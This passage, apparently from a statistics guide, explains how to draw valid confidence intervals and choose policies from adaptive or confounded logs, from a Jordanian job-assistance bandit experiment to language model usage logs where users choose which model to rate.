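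For the policy actually used, the model predicted a gain of 3.0 points in the share of months employed among cases placed in 2022 and 2023. The observed gain was 3.9 points, with an interval from 1.1 to 6.7. This is the best evidence that the model's predictions need not be inflated, but it comes from a favourable subgroup. Bansak and colleagues warned in their analysis plan that the pandemic might weaken the predictions, but did not plan this split by year. The model also predicted a gain for the 2020 and 2021 cohorts, but the trial found no detectable effect in them.

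## A job-assistance experiment in Jordan: logs written by a learning algorithm

Some experiments give later participants more of the treatments that worked for earlier ones. This helps the participants, but it produces an adaptive log, whose rows depend on one another. *An adaptive targeted field experiment* (Caria, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) describes one such experiment, which ran in Jordan from February to November 2019 with 1,663 Syrian refugees and 2,107 low-skilled Jordanians. Each person received one of four treatments: 65 dinars in cash (about $92), instruction on job interviews, a job-search plan with reminders, or a control package of 4 dinars and a leaflet. The outcome was whether the person had a job six weeks, two months and four months later.

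The experiment used a form of *Thompson sampling*, which assigns each treatment with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. The researchers divided participants into 16 groups by nationality, sex, education and work history. In each group, they chose among the four treatments with equal probability for one person in five and used Thompson sampling for the rest. A treatment with a 90% probability of being best therefore had a propensity of 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.77, and no propensity fell below 0.05.

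### What adaptive sampling does to an average

Suppose a treatment works for half of all people. An algorithm tries it on one person, and on a second only if it worked for the first. The treatment fails on the first person with probability 1/2, and its average in the log is then 0. Otherwise the average is 1/2 (a success, then a failure) or 1 (two successes), each with probability 1/4. The expected average is 0.375, below the true rate of 0.5, so the bias is downward, unlike the winner's curse. It arises because a first failure ends the sampling, so no later success can raise the average, while a first success leads to a second trial that can lower it.

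Resampling the rows, as the ordinary bootstrap does, does not reveal the bias, because it varies the outcomes but keeps the assignments that the algorithm made in response to the original outcomes. For example, a resample may leave out a treatment's early failures. With those results, the algorithm would have kept using the treatment, but the log has no rows for the extra people it would have treated.

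*Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) calculates the bias in each option's average under UCB1, a common algorithm that adds an allowance for uncertainty to each average and picks the option with the highest total. When two options are equally good and outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, each average is too low by about 1/(2√(2 log T)) standard errors after T rounds, which is 0.12 standard errors after 10,000 rounds and still 0.10 after a million. At 10,000 rounds, an upper 95% bound would fail in about 6.3% of runs and a lower bound in 3.9%, so the departures from 5% nearly cancel in a two-sided interval. The bias is much smaller for an option that is clearly the best.

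Learning algorithms also use weak options less over time. *Epsilon-greedy* algorithms pick at random with a small probability and otherwise take the option that looks best. If there are two options and the probability of a random pick at row t is 1/√t, the option that looks worse has a propensity of 0.005 at row 10,000, so a row with that option gets a weight of 200 under IPW. If the smallest propensity falls like t^(−α), the standard error shrinks like n^(−(1−α)/2). Halving the standard error takes four times as many rows if α is 0, but sixteen times as many if α is 1/2.

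### Learning on past rows and scoring on the next one

In their October 2026 work on adaptive experiments, Whitehouse and colleagues construct an interval for the gain of the best policy in a class over a stated baseline:

1. Using the first t − 1 rows, find the policy in the class with the highest IPW estimate. Row s gets the extra weight s^(−α) in this search, because later rows are noisier.
2. Use row t, which had no influence on the search, to estimate how much better this policy is than the baseline.
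3. Repeat for the next row, until the end of the log.
4. Average the scores, giving each a weight of one over its standard deviation, estimated from earlier rows only.

The score of row t and the final estimate are

$$g_t=\frac{\mathbf 1\{A_t=\hat\pi_{t-1}(X_t)\}-q(A_t\mid X_t)}{p_t(A_t\mid X_t)}\,Y_t,\qquad \hat\theta=\frac{\sum_t g_t/\hat\sigma_t}{\sum_t 1/\hat\sigma_t}$$

where q is the probability that the baseline would take the logged action and p is the propensity. Suppose that the baseline gives everyone the control package, the current policy recommends cash for a particular woman, and her propensities were 0.5 for cash and 0.1 for control. If she received cash and found a job, her row scores 2. If she received the control package and found a job, it scores −10. In every other case it scores 0.

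The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 × √n / Σ(1/σ̂). Each score is weighted by one over its estimated standard deviation, σ̂, so that every weighted score has a variance of about 1, as the central limit theorem for dependent rows requires. Analysts who combine estimates of unequal precision usually weight them by one over the variance instead.

Ties between prompts are not a problem for this average. If sixteen prompts are equally good, the leader may change as the log grows, but each new row still gives an unbiased estimate of the current leader's value, which is 0.60 for all sixteen.

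Searching the policy class again at every row would be slow. Whitehouse and colleagues show that the interval remains valid if the analyst searches again only when the log has grown by a fixed factor. The number of searches then grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rows. With searches at rows 625, 1,250, 2,500 and 5,000, a log of 10,000 rows needs four searches instead of thousands.

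### Why regret must shrink faster than the interval

Write θ(π) for the gain of policy π, θ* for the gain of the best policy in the class, and w for the weights after scaling them to add up to one. The error of the estimate then has two parts:

$$\hat\theta-\theta^*=\sum_t w_t\{g_t-\theta(\hat\pi_{t-1})\}\;-\;\sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi_{t-1})$$

Each term in the left-hand sum has mean zero given everything earlier in the log. A running total of such terms is a *martingale*, and here its distribution approaches a normal curve even though the rows depend on one another. The right-hand sum is the average regret of the policies learned along the way. Regret is never negative, so this sum biases the estimate downward.

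Suppose that α is 0, each score has a standard deviation of 1, and a policy learned from t rows has a regret of 0.5/√t. The average regret over n rows is then about 1/√n, which is one standard error. The estimate would be one standard error too low in a log of any length, and the interval's coverage would be 83%.

The standard guarantees for policy learning allow this. Kitagawa and Tetenov's bound on regret shrinks like 1/√n, and the best possible bound for adaptive logs shrinks at the same rate as the standard error. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore prove instead that, for any fixed population, expected regret eventually falls faster than the standard error. As the log grows, the learned policy assigns nearly everyone the same treatment as one of the best policies does. The two policies' estimated values then have nearly the same errors, so little noise remains that could make the worse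 policy look better.

This guarantee is pointwise and gives no minimum log length. In a log of realistic length, the regret can still make the upper end of the interval too low. The lower end is safer because regret only moves it down.

The method extends an idea from *Statistical Inference for the Mean Outcome Under a Possibly Non-Unique Optimal Treatment* (Luedtke and van der Laan, 2016). They assumed independent rows, allowed any treatment rule, and wanted an interval for the optimal value that allows for patients on whom treatment has no effect. The fitted rule for such patients may keep changing no matter how long the log is, so their estimator does not require the rule to converge. The width of its interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, faster than the width of an m-out-of-n bootstrap interval.

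Their argument relied on the false lemma that if √t times the regret of the latest policy tends to zero in probability, then √n times the average regret does too. In an invented counterexample, the policy learned at row t has a regret of 0 with probability 1 − 1/√t and a regret of 1 otherwise. The lemma's condition holds because bad policies become ever rarer. But over 10,000 rows about 200 of the policies are bad, so the average regret is about 0.02. If each score has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 0.01, so the estimate is about two standard errors too low, and a longer log does not help.

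*Correction Note* (Luedtke, Bibaut and van der Laan, 2021) repairs the lemma with a stronger condition, that the scaled regret must tend to zero *almost surely*, meaning within virtually every individual log. This rules out bad policies that keep returning. Whitehouse and colleagues instead use a condition on expected regret, which the counterexample also violates because its expected regret is 1/√t.

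### Coverage on artificial data and joke ratings

Whitehouse and colleagues simulated a treatment that helps 40% of people, does nothing for 30% and harms 30%. The policies were decision trees with at most two levels of questions. Infinitely many of them were optimal, each with a gain of 0.35 over a coin flip. The data came from an epsilon-greedy algorithm that chose at random with probability t^(−α) at step t.

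The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals in 250 simulated logs per setting. StabVar and CADR are earlier methods for evaluating a fixed policy on an adaptive log. Here, each used the second half of the log to evaluate a policy learned on the first half.

| α | Rows | Next-row scoring | StabVar, half split | CADR, half split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 88.0% | 88.8% | 88.0% |
| 0 | 15,000 | 93.2% | 94.0% | 92.4% |
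| 0.25 | 2,000 | 85.6% | 88.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.25 | 15,000 | 97.2% | 94.0% | 91.2% |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 77.2% | 85.6% | 48.0% |
| 0.5 | 15,000 | 80.4% | 88.4% | 47.6% |

Choosing and scoring the policy on the same rows gave coverage of only about 51% to 66%, and coverage was no better in longer logs. For α up to 0.25, next-row scoring had the narrowest intervals of the three methods in the table. At α = 0.5, next-row scoring's intervals missed the true gain in about a fifth of the logs, and StabVar's intervals were about 1.5 times as wide.

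The theory for next-row scoring includes every α below 1, so the method's low coverage at 0.5 means that 15,000 rows are too few for the theory to apply. Whitehouse and colleagues point to regret as a cause, since it shrank slowly at this α. Regret is probably not the only cause, because StabVar's coverage was 88% and CADR's was 48%, although both learned a policy on the first half of the rows and evaluated it on the second. The two methods differ in how they weight the rows and estimate the variance. Low coverage at α = 0.5 matters in practice because an algorithm needs an α of at least 0.5 to have the best possible guarantee on its own losses.

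A more realistic test used Jester, a dataset of joke ratings from −10 to 10. The "treatments" were five jokes plus a duplicate of the most popular one, which created a tie, and the context was a person's ratings of 20 other jokes. The best policy beat a random joke by about 2.2 rating points. Next-row scoring had coverage between 91.6% and 96.8% for α up to 0.25 and logs of 2,000 to 20,000 rows. At 20,000 rows, its intervals were the narrowest of any method with adequate coverage. Choosing and scoring on the same rows gave average estimates between 2.5 and 3.7, with coverage between 2% and 10%. The researchers did not report coverage for α = 0.5 on these data. They used a fast approximate search for the trees, which the theory does not cover.

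### The Jordanian results, analysed again

With four treatments and 16 groups, there are about 4.3 billion possible policies. Whitehouse and colleagues considered all of them except the baseline, which gives everyone the control package. They learned a first policy from about 20% of the log and searched again at the start of each day. Because every propensity is at least 5%, α is 0.

Caria and colleagues instead used the same Bayesian model both to choose the treatment with the highest expected employment rate for each group and to estimate its gain over the control package. The table compares the two methods' estimates in percentage points of employment, with 95% intervals in brackets. Whitehouse and colleagues computed the Bayesian figures for two and four months using Caria and colleagues' method.

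| Participants | Time | Next-row scoring | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6 weeks | 0.3 (−2.0 to 2.5) | 1.7 (0.1 to 3.3) |
| All | 2 months | 2.1 (−1.5 to 5.7) | 4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| All | 4 months | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.5) | 2.7 (0.6 to 4.9) |
| Syrians | 6 weeks | 0.3 (−2.7 to 3.3) | 1.5 (−0.7 to 3.9) |
| Syrians | 2 months | 7.1 (1.3 to 13.0) | 8.3 (4.1 to 12.6) |
| Syrians | 4 months | 3.4 (−0.7 to 7.5) | 5.0 (1.5 to 8.7) |
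| Jordanians | 6 weeks | −0.1 (−3.0 to 2.9) | 1.9 (−0.4 to 4.3) |
| Jordanians | 2 months | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.6) | 1.8 (−0.9 to 4.7) |
| Jordanians | 4 months | −2.5 (−5.5 to 0.6) | 1.0 (−2.1 to 4.2) |

For all participants together, every Bayesian interval excludes zero and every next-row interval includes it. The Bayesian model chooses and scores treatments on the same data, but this causes no winner's curse if its prior assumptions are right, because the model has already shrunk lucky results towards the average. Whitehouse and colleagues object that the model rules out exact ties. Under its prior, there is only a 4% chance that a group's two best treatments are within 1 percentage point of each other. Yet at six weeks, the model's intervals for the effect of every treatment include zero. Ruling out exact ties probably matters less than whether the prior implies effects of about the right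 size. If it implies larger differences than really exist, the model shrinks lucky results too little.

The next-row estimates, by contrast, are likely to be too low for the best policy, because the search will often pick the wrong treatment. The abstract of an earlier discussion paper, *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment*, reports that targeting raised employment by 1 percentage point, or 20%, which implies a comparison rate of about 5%. Each group has an average of 58 people per treatment, so at that employment rate the difference between two treatments within a group has a standard error of about 4 points. With estimates this likely to be too low, the intervals that include zero are weak evidence against tailoring.

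The strongest result is the gain for Syrians after two months, but it is one of nine in the table. Widening the next-row intervals so that all nine hold at once would make this one about −1 to 15 points. That correction is stricter than necessary, because the nine results overlap. The discussion paper also provides some support, since it found a sizeable effect of cash on Syrians' employment and earnings after four months.

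### A floor under the propensities

Next-row scoring requires the exact propensity of every action, and no propensity may fall faster than t to the power −α for some α below 1. Plain UCB algorithms violate this condition because they choose without randomness, so every propensity is 0 or 1. Plain Thompson sampling violates it because its propensities can fall exponentially. If a treatment is five standard deviations behind the leader, its propensity is about 3 in 10 million, and a row that received it would get a weight of 3.5 million. With the floor of 0.05 used in Jordan, no weight could exceed 20. An organisation has to add such a floor before it collects the data.

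### Drift

The method also assumes that all participants come from one unchanging population. *Drift* is a change over time in who arrives or in how well the actions work. In an adaptive log, drift can distort even a comparison between two equally good treatments. Suppose 200 people enrol in spring and 200 in autumn, and 30% of the spring group and 10% of the autumn group find jobs, whatever their treatment. The algorithm gives cash to half of the spring group and, after some lucky results, to 80% of the autumn group. The raw employment rate is 46/260, or 18%, with cash and 34/140, or 24%, without it. IPW corrects this and gives 20% for both.

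The larger problem is that the organisation wants to know what will happen next, and known propensities cannot solve that. Suppose cash raises employment by 8 points in spring and by nothing in autumn, and the log covers both equally. The estimated effect is about 4 points, and if the standard error is 1 point, the interval is roughly 2 to 6. Every bootstrap resample mixes spring and autumn rows in about equal shares, so the results cluster around 4 points. If the effect stays at zero from then on, the interval excludes the true value, and a longer log with the same mixture only narrows the interval around 4.

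Resampling whole months at a time would widen the interval and show that the effect varies, but it would still use only past data. Giving recent rows more weight helps if conditions change slowly, but the organisation can check that assumption about the future only by continuing to assign some new cases at random.

### Methods for other questions about adaptive data

Three other methods appear in the same literature. Their intervals are for different quantities, so an organisation can't choose among them by width alone.

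| Method | What the interval is for | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Next-row scoring | Gain of the best policy in a class | Regret that shrinks faster than the standard error |
| Cram | Value of the policy learned from the whole log | A learned policy that settles down |
| Bandit simulation | Average outcome if a learning algorithm runs again | A model of the outcomes of each action |
| Confidence sequence | Value of a policy fixed in advance, at every moment | Outcomes within known limits |

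The *cram* method is for an organisation that wants to deploy the policy it has just learned. Jia, Imai and Li (2024) developed it for independent rows in *The Cram Method for Efficient Simultaneous Learning and Evaluation*. With five batches, the analyst learns a policy on batch 1 and measures its gain over the baseline on batches 2 to 5, then learns a new policy on batches 1 and 2 and measures its gain over the previous one on batches 3 to 5, and so on. The sum of these gains estimates how much the policy learned from all five batches improves on the baseline. The sum leaves out the last update because no unused rows remain to measure its gain, so the method requires the policy to have almost stopped changing by then.

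Early updates change the treatment of many people, and cram measures them on most of the data. Sample splitting is the same method with only two batches. In simulations with 77 populations, cram's standard errors were more than 40% smaller than sample splitting's, about the same improvement as tripling the test set.

Another version, for adaptive logs, estimates the value of the logging algorithm's final policy. Whitehouse and colleagues warn that it may fail if α is 0.5 or more, or if the policy never settles, as can happen with ties. A wrong model can also keep the policy from settling. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (Guo and Xu, 2025) shows that LinUCB, a popular algorithm that predicts outcomes with a linear formula, may never settle if the true relationship is not linear. Next-row scoring does not require the logging algorithm to settle.

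Someone deciding whether to use a learning algorithm needs to know its average outcome over repeated runs. Suppose an algorithm settles on a treatment with a 60% success rate in four runs out of five, and on one with a 40% rate in the fifth. Its average success rate is 56%. The estimate from a single long log will be about 60% or about 40%, and in either case the ordinary confidence interval will be narrow and exclude 56%.

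In *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference*, Praharaj, Chang and colleagues (2026) estimate this average by simulation. They fit a model of each action's outcomes to the log, run the algorithm thousands of times on simulated outcomes, and average the results. In each run, the algorithm's assignments respond to the simulated outcomes, unlike in the ordinary bootstrap. They also use the simulations to estimate how much the average would change if an action's success rate were slightly different, which lets them convert uncertainty about the success rates into an interval for the average.

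Like next-row scoring, the method needs a log in which every action always had a positive probability of being chosen, but it avoids IPW's large weights. If the log was collected adaptively, the 95% interval with guaranteed coverage is 1.43 times as wide as the usual one for three actions with yes-or-no outcomes. In simulations, the usual interval often had good coverage too. The theory covers only algorithms that ignore context, so it would not apply to the targeting in Jordan.

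None of these intervals remains valid if an analyst checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look convincing. If an ordinary 5% test were run at ten evenly spaced points, about 19% of experiments with no real effect would produce a significant result at least once. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) addresses this with *confidence sequences*. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each row, with a probability of at least 95% that all of them contain the true value. The analyst can therefore stop at any time and for any reason. The earlier *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) also gives sequences that hold for logs of any length without a normal approximation, but it gives no theory of their width.

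Molitor (2026), in *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification*, uses such sequences to choose among a finite number of policies. Each of the m policies gets a sequence with an error rate of 5% divided by m, so that all m sequences hold simultaneously. The analyst drops a policy once its upper bound is below another policy's lower bound. With at least 95% probability, this never removes a best policy, so if two policies tie for best, both stay on the list indefinitely.

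The drawback is a wider interval. With a success rate near 60%, 10,000 rows and, for simplicity, weights of one, an ordinary lower bound is 0.8 percentage points below the estimate, while the lower bound from Molitor's formula is at least 2.0 points below it. With sixteen policies, Molitor's bound is at least 2.3 points below the estimate, compared with 1.3 for a simultaneous bound that the analyst computes once. The number of rows needed to single out the best policy is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the gap in value between the top two, so halving the gap requires about four times as many rows. Molitor also assumes that each policy's value stays constant. If the values drift, the analyst can end up discarding a policy that would later have become the best.

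## Language model usage logs: users who choose the model they rate

Unlike the Jordanian experiment, usage logs of language models often don't include the probability of each assignment, because users pick the model themselves from a menu. Suppose an organisation offers two equally good models, A and B. Half of the users approve of 80% of answers, whichever model wrote them, and pick A 80% of the time. The other half approve of 60% of answers and pick A 20% of the time.

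Four in five ratings of A then come from the generous users, so A's approval rate in the log is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.76, and B's is 0.64. With 100,000 independent yes-or-no ratings, the bootstrap gives a 95% interval of about 0.114 to 0.126 for the difference, but the true difference is zero. Neither bootstrapping nor sample splitting reveals the error, because every resample and each half of a split log has roughly the same mix of users as the full log. If the organisation uses the log to forecast the approval rate after moving everyone to A, it will predict 0.76, but the rate will stay at 0.70.

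An automatic router causes fewer problems than user choice because its choices depend only on its inputs. *Causal LLM Routing* (2025) learns a routing policy from logs that contain only the chosen model's outcome, and corrects for how the old policy assigned prompts. Frauen and colleagues call it an open question whether the prompt and logged context are enough for such a correction. When users choose the model, this information is probably not enough, since few logs record a user's patience or taste.

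### Randomising a few users and replaying the models

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, combine three sources of data:

- a large log in which users chose the model
- a small experiment in which a lottery chose it
- a replay, in which the organisation runs the models again on stored prompts and keeps the unrated answers.

Their causal graph has five variables: the context X, a hidden user state U, the model A, the answer M and the rating Y. U influences the choice of model and the rating. It has no arrow to M, so two users who send the same input to the same model get answers from the same distribution. A has no direct arrow to Y, so the model affects the rating only through its answer. This assumption could fail if the interface displays the model's name and users favour a brand.

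The main theorem gives the average rating that model a would receive in context x:

$$q(x,a)=E_{M\sim \mathrm{replay}(x,a)}\bigl[r(x,M)\bigr],\qquad r(x,m)=E\bigl[Y\mid X=x,\,M=m,\,\text{experiment}\bigr]$$

The scoring rule r comes from the experiment, and the answers it scores come from the replay. Averaging q over contexts gives the model's overall value. A scoring rule fitted to the log would give the wrong scores, even if it used the full text of every answer. In the example, generous users give 80% of the log's ratings of A's answers, so a rule fitted to the log would score those answers at about 0.76. In the experiment, each group gives half of the ratings of each model, so the rule fitted to the experiment scores A's answers at 0.70.

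The theorem needs five assumptions:

| Assumption | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| In the experiment, a lottery unrelated to the user picks the model | Users switch back to their favourite model |
| The replay gives the same distribution of answers as live use, and the experiment covers the same kinds of answers | The provider has updated the model, or the log lacks a document that the model retrieved |
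| The log, the experiment and later use share one outcome, and users in the same state rate the same answer alike | The experiment asks a different question from the log |
| Given the context and the model, the user's hidden state does not affect the answer | An impatient user cuts the conversation short |
| The experiment's contexts come from the target population | Only employees take part |

For models in the experiment, the lottery alone is enough to identify these values, because the average rating from users assigned to A is an unbiased estimate of A's value. The replay can make the estimate more precise, because it uses one scoring rule, based on the pooled ratings of all models' answers, to score many unrated answers. The log can also add precision, but it can't establish the comparison. With 2,000 users split evenly between A and B, an interval from the experiment alone extends 0.04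 either side of the estimate. This is seven times as wide as the log's interval, but its centre is, on average, the true value.

### Six ways to use the log

Jin and Syrgkanis compare six ways of fitting the scoring rule. In their main test, each method recommends one of 20 models for summarising a news article. A language model judged real summaries, but the researchers simulated the log and the experiment, using four types of user with different tastes. The table gives each method's average rank over 48 settings and how far its regret exceeded that of the best method in the same setting.

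| Method | Use of the log | Use of the experiment | Average rank | Excess regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVCI | Supplies ratings to pool with the experiment's | Also sets the pooling weight | 2.0 | 4.8% |
| OBS-Only | Fits the rule | None | 2.8 | 7.9% |
| EXP-Only | None | Fits the rule | 2.9 | 8.8% |
| Grounded | Makes a first prediction | Corrects it | 3.2 | 7.9% |
| CVCI-Residual | Makes a first prediction and helps to correct it | Helps to correct it and sets the weights | 4.4 | 24.0% |
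| Representation-EXP | Reduces each answer to a few features | Fits the rule on those features | 5.6 | 77.6% |

The gaps between the top four methods are small compared with the noise. EXP-Only ignores the log, so the log's size should not affect its regret. Yet with 20 randomised ratings, its average regret was 0.0170 in the runs with 2,000 logged ratings and 0.0140 in those with 20,000. Differences of about 0.003 may be luck, and most differences among the top four are smaller. More randomised ratings helped. With 200 of them and 20,000 logged ones, EXP-Only's average regret was 0.0118 and CVCI's was 0.0120.

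The ranking of methods also depends on what users value. When Jin and Syrgkanis changed the reward so that only summaries above a high threshold scored well, EXP-Only had the lowest average regret. In a second test, which used software patches, Representation-EXP was among the best methods when the reward depended mainly on a patch's size and focus, but it fell behind when the reward depended mainly on whether the patch fixed the bug.

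A method with low regret does not necessarily estimate values accurately. In the summarisation test, Representation-EXP made the worst recommendations but gave the most accurate estimates of the models' overall values, with a typical error of 0.020, compared with 0.048 for CVCI and OBS-Only and 0.084 for EXP-Only. A doubly robust correction increased the errors for every method tested except OBS-Only, probably because 100 randomised ratings of 20 models provide only about five ratings per model.

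Jin and Syrgkanis report regret and estimation errors, but no interval for the value of a selected policy. An organisation could get one by sample splitting, reserving half of the experiment to evaluate a policy chosen using the rest of the data. With 1,000 reserved users and two models, the interval extends about 0.04 on either side of the estimate. Using predictions fitted to the confounded log in the doubly robust formula can shorten the interval without biasing the estimate.

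### Conversations with several turns

Replaying a stored conversation with a different model keeps the user's later messages, even though the user wrote them in response to the original model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows that this can reverse a ranking of models. In one example, 100 users try each of two models, starting with a routine email. Both models produce a usable draft 90% of the time, but the new model's drafts are more often excellent, and an excellent draft leads the user to try something difficult next.

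| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on routine requests | 90% | 90% |
| Success on difficult requests | 30% | 70% |
| Routine and difficult requests in the second turn | 80 and 10 | 10 and 80 |
| Success in the second turn | 83.3% | 72.2% |

On the old model's second-turn requests, the new model would succeed 87.8% of the time, 4.4 points better than the old model. In a live trial, it does 11.1 points worse than the old model because it attracts harder requests, which lower its success rate by 15.6 points. Li proves that replay and live trials estimate different quantities, so collecting more data does not make their results agree. They are guaranteed to rank the models the same way if the difference between the models on the same prompts is large enough compared with the shift in prompts and the variation in the new model's performance across them.

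Users change their behaviour with the model. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) reports a live test of a coding agent in which users sent 32% fewer messages on average with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4, and their satisfaction was 7.8% lower. The difference in message counts alone would make an analysis with one row per message weight the two models differently. Later prompts also depend on the user, which violates the assumption that the user's state doesn't affect the answer, as Jin and Syrgkanis acknowledge. Logs of multi-step agents therefore need different estimators.

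### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

If there is no experiment, the organisation can ask how wrong the log could be. *Sensitivity analysis* assumes a limit on the influence of hidden factors and computes every value consistent with it. The most common version, the *marginal sensitivity model*, limits how far a hidden factor can change the odds of choosing a model:

$$\frac1\Gamma\;\le\;\frac{p(x,u)/(1-p(x,u))}{p(x)/(1-p(x))}\;\le\;\Gamma$$

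Here p(x) is the propensity given the recorded context, and p(x, u) is the propensity given both the recorded context and the hidden factor. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. In the opening example, p(x) is 0.5, so the odds are 1. The generous users choose A with odds of 4 and the others with odds of 1/4, so the correct Γ is 4.

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, turned this model into a way of choosing policies. The limit on the odds implies that a row's true weight lies between

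$$1+\frac1\Gamma\left(\frac1{p(x)}-1\right)\quad\text{and}\quad 1+\Gamma\left(\frac1{p(x)}-1\right)$$

With Γ at 4, each weight is between 1.25 and 5, where ordinary IPW would use 2. A's value is lowest when its approving ratings get the smallest weight, 1.25, and its other ratings get larger weights that keep the average at 2, so that the rows still represent the whole population. That lowest value is 0.5 × 0.76 × 1.25 = 0.475. A's highest possible value is 0.85, and B's range is 0.40 to 0.775. A's value minus B's could therefore be anything from −0.30 to 0.45.

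The range first includes zero when Γ is 1.5, which corresponds to a hidden factor that moves the probability of choosing A from 50% to 60% or 40%. The real confounding in the example is much stronger. Weaker confounding is enough to bring zero into the range because the calculation assumes the hidden factor is as closely related to the ratings as the limit allows, while the real user types predict ratings only loosely. An experiment that found no difference between the models would show that Γ is at least 1.5 in this log.

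### Bootstrapping the ends of the range

The range above ignores sampling error. Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*, add it as follows:

1. Fix Γ.
2. Resample the log, estimate the propensities again, and compute the lowest and highest possible estimates.
3. Repeat many times. The 2.5th percentile of the lowest estimates and the 97.5th percentile of the highest ones form the 95% interval.

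The new interval has valid coverage because one of the allowed sets of weights is the true one, and the ordinary bootstrap interval with those weights would be valid. In every resample, the estimate with the true weights lies between the lowest and highest estimates over all allowed weights, so the new interval contains the ordinary one. These extremes are quick to compute because the worst case gives large weights to all outcomes on one side of a cut-off and small weights to the rest.

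In the opening example, the intervals for the difference between A and B would be approximately:

| Ratings in the log | Usual 95% interval | 95% interval with Γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.064 to 0.176 | −0.336 to 0.486 |
| 100,000 | 0.114 to 0.126 | −0.304 to 0.454 |
| 10 million | 0.119 to 0.121 | −0.300 to 0.450 |

More rows remove the sampling error at each end, but the ends stay 0.75 apart. Only a smaller Γ, justified by better records or randomisation, can narrow this range.

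### Choosing a policy under hidden confounding

Kallus and Zhou choose the policy with the largest worst-case gain over a baseline. A natural baseline here is to let users keep choosing, because its value is the log's average rating, 0.70, regardless of confounding. Moving everyone to A would change approval by between −0.225 and 0.15. Since it could lower approval, the organisation would keep letting users choose. Kallus and Zhou prove that if Γ is large enough, the chosen policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from an error that shrinks at the rate 1/√n.

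Their original formula divides by the sum of the weights but does not hold the average weight at its known value. For the opening example, it gives a range of −0.43 to 0.62, when −0.30 to 0.45 is possible. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) derives a direct formula for the narrowest valid range and an estimator with the smallest possible variance in large samples. In simulations with Γ at 6, the paper's method produced policies that improved on random assignment by 0.89, compared with 0.40 for Kallus and Zhou's method and 0.09 for standard IPW. With Γ at 2, the improvement was 1.12 for the paper's method and 1.31 for standard IPW, so protecting against confounding can lead to a worse policy when there is little confounding.

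Hess and colleagues also prove a simultaneous bound for all policies in a class, but it is too loose for most purposes. For outcomes between 0 and 1, Γ = 4 and 100,000 rows, the 95% bound allows an error of 0.23 even without the term for the size of the class. An organisation would usually do better to choose the policy on one part of the log and bootstrap the ends of its range on the rest.

The hardest step is choosing Γ. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025; latest version July 2026) describes two ways to do it. One is to leave out each recorded variable in turn and see how much the estimated odds of treatment change, assuming a hidden factor is about as influential as a recorded one. The other is to use an experiment as a reference and increase Γ until the log's lower bound is no longer above the experiment's.

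They apply their method to the JTPA training data, this time studying the effect of taking part, which applicants chose, rather than the effect of the offer, which the lottery determined. Ignoring confounding leads to a policy that trains almost everyone. With larger values of Γ, the method selects people with more education and lower past earnings. In data on the preschool programme Head Start, ignoring confounding leads to a policy that enrols no children, while the robust method gives priority to children from poorer families whose mothers have less education.

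However, recorded variables can be a poor guide to hidden ones. Kallus and Zhou note that an observational study found 40% to 50% less heart disease among women on hormone replacement therapy, but researchers stopped that treatment early in the parallel randomised trial because heart disease had increased.

### Twenty rows from the same user

The 100,000 ratings in the opening example were independent. In practice, they might come from 5,000 users with 20 ratings each. If two ratings from the same user have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the average rating is larger than for independent rows by a factor of

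$$1+(m-1)\rho=1+19\times0.2=4.8$$

where m is the number of rows per user and ρ the correlation. The log then holds as much information as about 21,000 independent ratings, and the interval for the average should be 2.2 times as wide. Uneven use makes this worse. If the number of ratings per user still averages 20 but has a standard deviation of 20, the factor is 8.8, because heavy users supply a large share of the rows.

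To account for this, the bootstrap should draw users with replacement and keep all the rows of each user drawn. Sample splitting should also keep each user's rows together. Otherwise the search can fit a policy to a user's habits in one part of the log, and the same habits can raise the policy's estimated value in the other.

The same problem occurs in benchmarks with groups of related questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that standard errors were up to three times as large when they accounted for these groups. Even a tiny correlation matters when the groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared two models on 12,032 questions from 14 subjects and estimated a correlation within subjects of only 0.0002, but this raised the variance by 19%.

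Resampling groups works poorly when there are few of them, for example when most of a log comes from ten corporate customers. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that the resulting standard errors are too small, and that the usual corrections help but still depend on which groups are in the sample. With ten equally large customers whose averages are roughly normal, the bootstrap standard error is about 5% too small, and the multiplier should be 2.26 instead of 1.96. Without these two corrections, a nominal 95% interval has coverage of about 90%.

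Long conversations can contain even less information than the formula suggests. In a simplified linear model, Li finds that extra turns reduce the variance if the user and the model respond weakly to each other, but increase it if they respond strongly, because the effect of a chance event early in the conversation then grows with every turn.

### Ratings that only some users give

Most users never rate an answer, and dissatisfied users are more likely to do so. Suppose 80% of answers are good, and users rate 2% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 1,000 answers would produce 16 approvals and 20 complaints, an apparent success rate of 44%. Randomly assigning models to users does not prevent this. If response rates depend only on whether the answer was good, a better model still gets the higher score, but the difference is exaggerated in this example. A model with 85% good answers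 would score 53%, so a gap of 5 points would look like one of 9. If one model's bad answers annoy users more than another's, and users therefore rate them more often, the ranking can also be wrong.

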